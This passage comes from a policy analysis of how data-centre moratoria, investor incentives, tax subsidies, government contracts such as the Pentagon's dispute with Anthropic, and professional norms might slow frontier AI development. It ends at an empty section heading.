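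Many of the measures use a 25-megawatt limit, meant roughly to allow ordinary data centres and exclude giant ones. A 25-megawatt site can still run about 18,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months. Frontier labs now want far more than one such site provides, but they could link several. O’Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that Jessica Christopher, who wrote the ten-year ban on larger data centres in Ottawa, Kansas, suggested putting 25 megawatts there and 25 more in each of two nearby towns. Splitting a training run across sites is harder than splitting services for customers, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023.

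Grove City, near Columbus, chose a voting requirement instead of a ban. Any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day must now win a citywide vote. The measure passed with 54.6% of the vote, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Its supporters wanted to stop the developer Headwaters from building a campus on 310 acres of farmland.

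The drafters of one Ohio city's ballot measure mentioned data centres only as an example, because they feared that a developer would accuse the city of discriminating against one industry. Urbana, another Ohio city, already faces a lawsuit over its ban. The measure's general wording may also affect other projects, and opponents warned that a new high school might need a citywide vote. WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026) reports that supporters had raised just over $3,500 by the time of the preliminary filings, and opponents $145,000.

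Wiscasset, Maine, which had fought off a data centre in 2025, voted 1,363 to 713 for a moratorium on new and expanded data centres. The town will not accept, review or approve applications for six months, unless it ends the pause early or extends it, according to Budion in *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*. O'Connor points out in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* that most of the other Maine towns that passed moratoria are unlikely ever to attract a large data centre.

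### Moratoria in whole states

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres in July 2026. It applies to those that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). For up to a year, the state will issue them no discretionary environmental permits, except for applications it had already judged complete. Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* says that projects can go ahead once the state has set standards for energy, water and air quality. The order probably affects frontier labs little, since the largest data centres had not been going to New York, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026).

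A moratorium in Texas would matter much more, because OpenAI's first Stargate campus is in Abilene and Slade and colleagues report that Texas has overtaken Virginia in data centre growth. Governor Greg Abbott had already paused new grid connections for data centres during an audit. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals and construction.

Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts across the state. By mid-November they had about 150,000 signatures and were likely to need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

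### Counting the projects that opposition stopped

The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Tom's Hardware reports another 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

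These totals probably overstate the effect. They include delays as well as outright defeats, so a $17 billion project near Atlanta was counted in 2025 after the county imposed a 180-day pause. In the three months that included that pause, opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine. The tracker relies on public documents such as news reports, legal filings and social media, and its author told WIRED (*New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025) that more construction and more press coverage could raise the count.

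For comparison, the largest data centre companies expected to invest $745 billion in 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with the tracker's, because spending on a blocked project would have been spread over several years. The published totals also don't show how many developers took their plans elsewhere, which is the most important information for judging deterrence.

Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) cites a February estimate by Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the data centre capacity due in 2026 might be delayed. Power shortages, slow permits and community opposition all contribute to that figure.

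### Congress pulls both ways

Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up approval of energy projects and make data centres pay more of their costs. The Senate passed it later that month by 62 to 33 (KSL, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176 (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). President Trump supports the bill but had not signed it by 3 December.

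The bill would give federal agencies at most two years to decide on environmental approvals. Opponents could sue under the main environmental review law only if they had taken part in the public comment period, and they would have 150 days to do so, down from six years in most cases. Even if they won, the court could not cancel the permit, according to Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*. A data centre on private land may not need major federal approval, but the pipelines and power lines that serve it often do.

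Other parts of the bill protect ratepayers, the households and businesses that share the grid. The version that went to the Senate floor would make data centres pay for the power plants and lines built to serve them, even if they ended their contracts early. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) reports that a separate House bill on electricity costs had passed by 417 to 3 in September, but that Senate Democrats blocked it.

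Two other bills contain only restrictions. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would require data centres to disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and would limit tax benefits to those that meet efficiency and sustainability standards.

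Higher electricity costs are unlikely to deter a frontier lab. Applied Digital has leased out 200 megawatts of the Harwood campus for about $5 billion over 15 years, or $333 million a year. Suppose the tenant fills that space with 143,000 chips at $40,000 each and replaces them every five years, at a cost of about $1.1 billion a year. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity adds about $105 million a year. If ratepayer protections raised the electricity bill by half, the tenant's total costs would rise by about 3%. Getting permits a year sooner could easily be worth more than that extra cost to a lab in a race, so the federal bill may speed up frontier AI overall.

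### Whether these limits deter risky AI

People mostly oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports that some also object to AI itself, including the risk that it could kill everyone. But the rules adopted in response address the local complaints. A developer can answer most of these by paying for its own power, recycling its cooling water and building further from houses. These measures don't make a model safer, and the rules apply equally to careful and reckless labs.

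The limits don't distinguish between uses either. A lab with too little capacity has to choose between serving customers and training new models, and if it expects to win a race to AGI, it might well put training first. Training is also easier to move, because it can run wherever there is enough power, while customers notice slower replies when they are served from far away.

Some towns already expect projects to move. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring city in Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Applied Digital says it chose Harwood for its cool climate, access to energy and "pro-business landscape". Developers can also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1,000-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, well before most of the American bans. Export controls on chips give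 the US federal government some control over how much a lab can build there, but American local governments have no such power.

Local bans also affect labs unevenly. A ban in Trenton hurts only whichever company wanted to build there, so it is more like one lab slowing down alone than a rule that applies to every lab. According to National Law Review, sites that already have approvals and power are likely to become more valuable, which would favour companies that built early.

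No public evidence shows that a local vote or moratorium has slowed any frontier training run. The training delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were for security and safety, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. In Ohio, projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely proceed, according to WVXU. It is also too early to see much effect, because on Harwood's schedule, a project that voters blocked in November 2026 would have opened in late 2028. If AGI arrives before then, the November votes will have done little to delay it.

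Local approval could still help governments enforce other limits. An auditor checking how labs use their compute has to know where the large sites are, and permit applications help identify them. But the applications may not reveal who is using the chips. Applied Digital didn't name its tenant when it announced the Harwood lease. Local television later identified the tenant as Oracle, which rents computing power to other companies, so knowing the tenant doesn't reveal whose models will be trained there.

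## Investors, subsidies and government contracts

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That is more than 25 times what it earned in the previous 12 months. No lab can make commitments like this without shareholders and lenders who expect AI to be enormously profitable. If these investors expect a rule to reduce or delay those profits, the lab will find it harder to raise money, possibly long before the rule takes effect. Governments also pay for AI development through tax breaks, subsidies and contracts, and they can attach conditions to this support.

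### What a delay costs an investor

Suppose a lab has a probability p of winning a prize worth V in t years, and investors want an annual return of r. A simple estimate of the lab's value today is pV / (1 + r)^t. A rule that delays AGI raises t. It may also change p, and whether it does matters more than the delay.

Suppose three equally matched labs are competing and investors require a 15% annual return. If a rule delays all three by a year, each still has a one-in-three chance of winning, and its value falls by 13%, because 1/1.15 is 0.87. If one lab delays alone and its chance drops to one in five, its value falls by 48%.

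| Who delays for a year | What the investor owns | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs | Any of the labs | 13% |
| One lab | Only that lab | 48% |
| One lab | Equal stakes in all three | 2.6% |

An investor might therefore accept a common rule and still sell the shares of a lab that slowed down alone. The exception is the last row, where an investor who owns all three labs loses almost nothing when one falls behind, because the others become more likely to win. Index funds are in roughly this position, and Google is to some extent, since it owns Anthropic shares and builds competing models. Founders and employees usually have most of their wealth in one lab, so they stand to lose more if it slows down alone.

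A delay can also pay for itself if it prevents a disaster that would make the shares worthless. The shared delay breaks even if it multiplies the chance of avoiding disaster by 1.15, for example by raising it from 80% to 92%. The lone delay would have to multiply that chance by 1.92. If the chance is already above 52%, even raising it to 100% wouldn't compensate the lab's investors.

Investors have less reason to think about the very worst outcomes. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them, or between Anthropic and a supermarket chain, can ignore that possibility, so a high share price is not evidence that the market considers AI safe.

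Prices also move before a rule exists. If investors see a 40% chance of the shared one-year delay, each lab's value falls by about 5% straight away. It falls by another 8% if the rule passes, and recovers if the rule fails. Measuring only the reaction on the day of the vote would miss a large part of the effect.

### Three days in the autumn of 2026

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday, 12 September. On Monday, the next trading day, shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns about 13% of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% and closed 10.7% lower, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. Shares in the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix fell 6.4% and the country's main share index fell 3.3%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026).

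Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's call, so investors were selling even at the prospect of shared restraint. This is consistent with the example, since even a shared delay has a cost. Shared restraint would hurt a chip supplier such as SK Hynix, which sells memory whichever lab wins. It gains nothing from the labs keeping their relative positions, and it loses orders if they all buy less.

But SoftBank had other problems. Mint mentions its heavy borrowing and a possible delay to OpenAI's stock market listing, and SoftBank's shares were already well below their June peak. Chip-heavy share indices in South Korea and Taiwan had risen by about 60% that year, according to The Tribune's *Global AI stocks slide as tech leaders call for a slower development* (2026), which gave investors profits to take. Lenders seem to have been less worried. The next day, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn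 more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had secured a loan nearly $2 billion larger than its target.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards American technology companies, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. They also worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. The fall doesn't show how much each fear contributed, and investors had already had a full day of trading to react to the election.

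The third case appears to contradict the idea that investors punish a company for showing restraint on its own. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced its six-week training delay, according to WPXI. The rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value.

Three things other than the training delay helped Anthropic's shares that day, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indices at the close, investors were speculating that November revenue had beaten expectations, and an announcement about encryption was reportedly coming. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the first two as good news for the shares and the delay as bad news. The $190 billion gain therefore can't be attributed simply to investors valuing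 caution.

The delay wasn't entirely new either, since prospective investors had heard about it in October. At a 15% annual return, a six-week delay should reduce a lab's value by only about 1.6% if it doesn't affect the lab's chance of winning. That change would be too small to detect in a share price that had already risen 24% from its 25 November low by the close of the previous trading day. We can conclude only that investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

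### Measuring the effect of a rule

Economists use event studies to try to isolate an announcement's effect on a share's price. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return around the announcement, and subtract the predicted return from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market for its H20 chip shows why it matters to subtract the effect of wider market movements from a change in share price. On 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that a new licence requirement would cost it about $5.5 billion. Its shares fell by about 7% the next day, but the Nasdaq also fell by about 3%. Nvidia's shares usually move further than the index, so the abnormal return (the part that market movements don't explain) was probably smaller than the four-point gap.

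*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists including several from the Federal Reserve, averages over many such events. It looks at American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had put under export controls. These suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of about −2.5%, a combined loss of $130 billion. The controls covered many technologies besides AI chips, but the result suggests that cutting off some of a supplier's customers clearly costs its shareholders money and that most suppliers can survive the loss.

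*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines how Italian shares performed when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. During the ban, the shares of companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed companies. That is a surprisingly large effect for a short ban that many employees could get around with a VPN, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of it. If the estimate is even roughly right, much of the cost of restricting an AI product falls on its users.

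Neither study measures how a limit on the pace of development would affect the labs. This was hard to measure before 2026 because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares. Google and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from advertising. Now that Anthropic is listed, economists could measure the effect much better if Congress voted on such a limit, especially by comparing Anthropic's shares with those of its suppliers.

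### Whether restraint could make investors richer

Investors as a group may be spending too much on AI even if AI endangers nobody. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions. As in Gan's model, the industry as a whole gains nothing from that contest. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, which means a third of it is excess, and around three times that level where demand is less elastic.

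A simpler contest than the paper's shows how a limit could help. Three labs compete for a prize of $900 billion, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. Each lab does best by spending $200 billion when the others do the same, which leaves it an expected profit of $100 billion. If a rule halved all three labs' spending, each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, and its expected profit would double to $200 billion. Even if the rule also delayed the prize by a year, each would expect a profit of about $161 billion. But a lab that halved its spending alone would have a one-in-five chance and an expected profit of only $80 billion.

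So the labs' owners have a financial reason to want a limit that none of them would adopt alone. Their suppliers have the opposite interest, because the $300 billion that the labs save would otherwise go to Nvidia, SK Hynix and the data centre builders. A pension fund that owned both labs and suppliers would gain less from the rule than one that owned only labs. Customers could also lose if less investment meant fewer or more expensive products. This is the usual complaint about cartels, and a reason for a government, rather than the companies, to set the limit.

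The working paper also finds that debt makes the eventual bust worse. AI chips have few other uses, so companies forced to sell them quickly must all turn to the same few buyers, at falling prices. "Circular" deals, in which companies in the sector finance one another, can pass losses from one company to the next. For example, if a chipmaker invests in a lab that uses the money to buy its chips, and the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

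The timing of a rule therefore matters. A limit that arrives before the labs have borrowed and signed contracts prevents some of the excess, while a later one reduces the income they were counting on to pay their bills and could itself set off the bust. Anthropic has already signed cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft worth $252 billion, payable "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi quotes. Such a company could survive a cap on the share of compute used for research more easily than a ban on running large clusters, because it could still use the compute it had contracted for to serve customers.

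### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, including an extra allotment for the banks, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). American law requires a company selling shares to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it a week later.

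In Anthropic's IPO filing, 93 of the 335 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also has a legal reason to list so many, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a serious omission from a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A long list of warnings is an easy way to guard against such lawsuits, so the page count is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are.

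Anthropic tells investors that a serious accident involving any lab's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives its shareholders a reason to care about safety at OpenAI and xAI, much as the owners of one nuclear plant have a reason to care about safety at others. Anthropic also warns that its opinions on AI policy could lead to selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports, citing Politico.

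Anthropic tells investors that its safety commitments could slow it down against rivals, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). In an earlier draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but did not say how much it spends. Anthropic had separately published that about 6% of the compute for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

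The same investors learn that they are paying for fast development. Anthropic says its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Zvi, who read the October filing closely, describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay and the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced a month later go a little further.

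Shareholders who dislike any of this can do little except sell. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, however many new shares the company issues. A separate trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. The Business Times quotes Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who calls the arrangement "deviously self-serving" and thinks it should make the shares cheaper.

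This structure could help or harm safety, because public shareholders can't force the founders to race or to slow down. A falling share price would still put some pressure on Anthropic, which pays employees partly in shares and may need to raise more money. That pressure is probably weak for now, since the company had $132 billion in cash and investments even before the listing.

### Tax breaks and public computers

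Much of AI's public funding rewards building quickly. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over about six years. For a profitable company that pays tax at 21% and wants a 15% return, this is worth about 4% of the chips' price. *The AI investment race* estimates that investment is already well above the efficient level. If so, a further discount makes the excess larger. A company with no taxable profit gets less immediate help, so the deduction favours a profitable company like Google over a lab that is losing money.

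Most American states also exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. To qualify, a data centre must normally bring $150 million of investment and 50 jobs, whatever its computers will be used for.

A state could make its sales tax exemption on chips conditional on a lab following its own safety framework. By the earlier estimate, filling 200 megawatts of the Harwood campus takes 143,000 chips that cost about $5.7 billion. In a state with a 6% sales tax, an exemption on those chips is worth about $340 million, while the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. A lab would have far more reason to follow its framework if breaking it meant losing the exemption. CNAS similarly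 recommends that the federal government attach basic safety and security conditions to its permits for AI infrastructure.

Subsidies have carried strict conditions before. Chipmakers that took money under the CHIPS Act of 2022 had to promise not to expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government can demand the money back if they do. But the company that gets a data centre's tax exemption is often a landlord or a cloud provider, which has no control over how a lab trains its models. It would have to pass the condition on in its contract with the lab. States also compete for data centres, so a developer could choose a state with weaker conditions. A condition on a federal tax break would avoid that competition, because it would apply in every state.

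Public compute is a subsidy that governments can more easily direct towards caution, because they decide who uses it. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme since 2024 that gives academic researchers computing time, and SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, less than 4% of the number that the capacity leased at Harwood could hold. That is enough for a lot of useful safety research on smaller models, but far too few to change which companies lead AI development.

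### Governments as customers

A large customer can demand safety without passing a law. CNAS expects governments and businesses to care more about safety than consumers do, and recommends that governments use their purchases to signal that it matters to them. The US government already uses contracts to influence how models behave, though for a different purpose. A July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency could require an independent audit in the same way.

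Government contracts are small relative to the leading labs' revenue. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, slightly more than a day's revenue by the autumn of 2026. A contract can still matter because it reassures private customers and brings in business from the many companies that work for the government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested how much these effects matter.

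Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use", and had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems if it kept the two exceptions. Anthropic refused to drop them, arguing that current AI isn't reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

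On 27 February 2026, Trump and defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them for department work. Anthropic replied in a second statement that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad categories of use.

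Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one designation and Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, but MeriTalk notes that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

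The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the motive is good, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked.

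The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that an army can't easily depend on a product its supplier might redesign to refuse an order, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what the military may do. But the Pentagon could have addressed these concerns by ending the contract. By also restricting what its contractors could use, it made the refusal more expensive than losing one customer. According to The National Law Review, the ban's limits are unclear enough that some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether.

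This creates the reverse of the incentive CNAS recommends. Scientific American reported during the dispute that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, so Anthropic was holding out alone and its competitors were available to replace it. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the ruling could also reach other American suppliers that restrict how the government uses their technology.

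It is less certain how strongly this deters other labs. Anthropic's reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the ban, and the judges cited this when they questioned how much the label had hurt the company. A smaller company that sells mainly to the military couldn't afford to lose its contracts by taking the same position. Some chief executives might also lose their jobs over it, whereas the founders' special share protects Amodei from angry shareholders. The dispute was also about how the military may use a model, and doesn't directly affect how fast a lab develops the next one. If Congress wrote limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, every supplier would have to offer the same terms, and no lab would be penalized for holding out alone.

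Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still stop buying from a lab whose safeguards it disliked, but it would need evidence of sabotage or deception to call that lab a supply chain risk under this law.

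## Research culture and professional norms

The Pentagon's blacklist put pressure on Anthropic as a company. A rule can also put pressure on the people who work at a lab, because most of them want their colleagues, friends and families to approve of what they do.

Legal scholars call one form of this pressure the expressive effect of law. When a legislature bans something, people learn that their society disapproves of it, and some stop doing it even if nobody is likely to catch them. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, thought the idea made most sense for laws that try to change social norms. He also warned against passing a law for its message if its consequences would be bad.

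Some Swiss cantons used to fine people who didn't vote, but only about a dollar. *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk, 2007) found that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the fine. Hardly anyone votes to save a dollar, so the law probably mattered because it marked voting as a duty. This effect may be weaker for AGI researchers, because voting takes an hour at most and giving up AGI work might mean losing millions of dollars.

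### When a message is enough

In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the law professor Richard McAdams describes two ways a law can change behaviour without punishing anyone. It can give people information, for example that a danger is worse than they thought. It can also help them coordinate, by changing what each expects the others to do.

Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 5 on average and racing is worth 5.5, so it races. If a new law raises that estimate to 60%, slowing down is worth 6 and racing 5.8, so the lab slows down without being fined.

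If racing alone were worth 12, each lab would do better by racing whatever it expected its rival to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which a message can't solve. Rasmusen (2017) explains in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* that the state then has to change the payoffs by punishing whoever breaks the rule. An unenforced limit on AI development could therefore work in the middle range of risk that Fudenberg and Koh identified, where labs race only because they expect others to, but not where the risk to the labs is low.

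Frederick Schauer's *The Force of Law* (2015), which Rasmusen also reviewed, is more sceptical. Schauer thinks most people won't change their behaviour without the threat of coercion, and doubts that many look to the law to learn what is right. But he counts shaming, a lost reputation and exclusion from a group as coercion, so on his account too, an AGI ban would work if it made researchers ashamed of their jobs. He and McAdams disagree more about a ban that carries no social penalty.

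Whether breaking a ban hurts a researcher socially depends on whose approval the researcher wants. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a law depends on the groups they are committed to, as well as on the penalties. A researcher whose friends all work at frontier labs may care little that the public disapproves, and might even take pride in defying a law that those friends consider ignorant.

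This happened with encryption in the 1990s, when American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Established companies largely obeyed, and Netscape gave foreign customers a weaker version of its browser. But many programmers thought the law absurd, and some wore T-shirts printed with encryption code in protest. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad anyway, and the government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. It relaxed most of the export controls in 2000.

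### An AGI ban that people could evade

A ban on AGI research would be hard to define, and a determined group could evade it by describing its work vaguely. The ban might still slow the field, because most researchers want to publish and journal editors would hesitate to accept work the law forbids. Researchers also like to think their work does some good, or at least no harm. If the police were authorised to investigate attempts to build AGI, cautious universities would avoid such work, even if prosecutors could only charge people with some related offence.

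Frontier labs already keep their best methods secret, so losing the chance to publish would matter less to their staff than to academics. A ban would probably most affect students choosing a field, and that would take years to slow the labs. By then the labs may need fewer people. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and professional disapproval can't make it leave for another job.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped, or develop them far more slowly than they could, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and geoengineering. Countries have mostly held back from these without a world government forcing them to. Such lists are probably incomplete because a technology that nobody builds leaves few records.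 However, few of Grace's examples offered a single company a chance to dominate the world economy.

Some opponents of AGI hope for a moral stigma much stronger than ordinary disapproval. If the public came to see AI research as shameful, they argue, researchers would move to other well-paid computing jobs, and investors and suppliers would avoid the labs for fear of sharing the blame. AI researchers are used to being admired, so they may be less prepared for stigma than scientists in fields that have always been controversial. Stigma could also make it easier for governments to agree on a ban, as horror at gas attacks in the First World War made it easier to ban chemical weapons.

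The tobacco industry's experience suggests that stigma has limits. Many investors have refused to own tobacco shares for decades, and few people boast of working for a cigarette company, but the large companies remain profitable and still fill their jobs. Tobacco companies also depend on people choosing to buy cigarettes, whereas a lab that uses AI mainly to build better AI could continue with far fewer willing customers.

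### Stem cells and gene-edited babies

Biology offers better evidence, because governments have restricted biological research that many people thought immoral. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private money.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They estimated the amount of follow-on research by counting how often later papers cited important early papers on these cells. They then compared citations by American and foreign authors before and after the policy, using papers from a comparable area of biology to allow for differences unrelated to the policy.

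American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The field then began to recover, led by scientists at elite American institutions and those with foreign collaborators. Scientists with fewer resources had a harder time getting around the policy.

The 35% to 40% includes the effect of losing funding as well as any effect of disapproval, so it doesn't measure disapproval alone. The policy may even have strengthened some people's support for the research. In 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell science, much of it for work the federal government wouldn't fund.

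He Jiankui's experiment is a purer case of professional disapproval. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. He went ahead even though Chinese guidelines had barred implanting such embryos since 2003, without setting a clear penalty, and scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called such work irresponsible. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some tried to talk him out of them, but they did not raise the alarm publicly.

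More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment within about a day of the announcement, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In the six years after the announcement, nobody else publicly claimed the birth of a gene-edited baby, although the basic technique is cheap and thousands of laboratories use it.

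Disapproval was only one reason for this restraint. The technique was also unsafe, and many countries banned its use in embryos meant for pregnancy. The taboo may be weakening. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, though it promised to establish safety before attempting a pregnancy.

AI and embryo research both depend on fairly small groups of highly trained people who know one another and could easily find other work. But AI is harder to restrain in other ways.

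| | Embryo research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Governments, universities and charities, with some private investment | Private investors and customers |
| Approval before an experiment | Ethics committees, and medical regulators for any treatment | Usually only the lab's own managers |
| Reward for going first | Prestige, and perhaps a modest business | Possibly the largest commercial prize in history |
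| Evidence of a violation | A pregnancy, a child and medical records | A model that may never leave the company |
| View within the profession | Nearly unanimous against edited babies in 2018, but divided on stem cells | Divided, even among people who fear extinction |

Limiting federal grants would have little effect on a frontier lab. A professional norm against building risky AGI could do more, but nearly all scientists came to oppose creating gene-edited babies partly because almost nobody in the field was doing it, whereas in AI the people whose disapproval would matter most already work at the labs.

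### What employees may report

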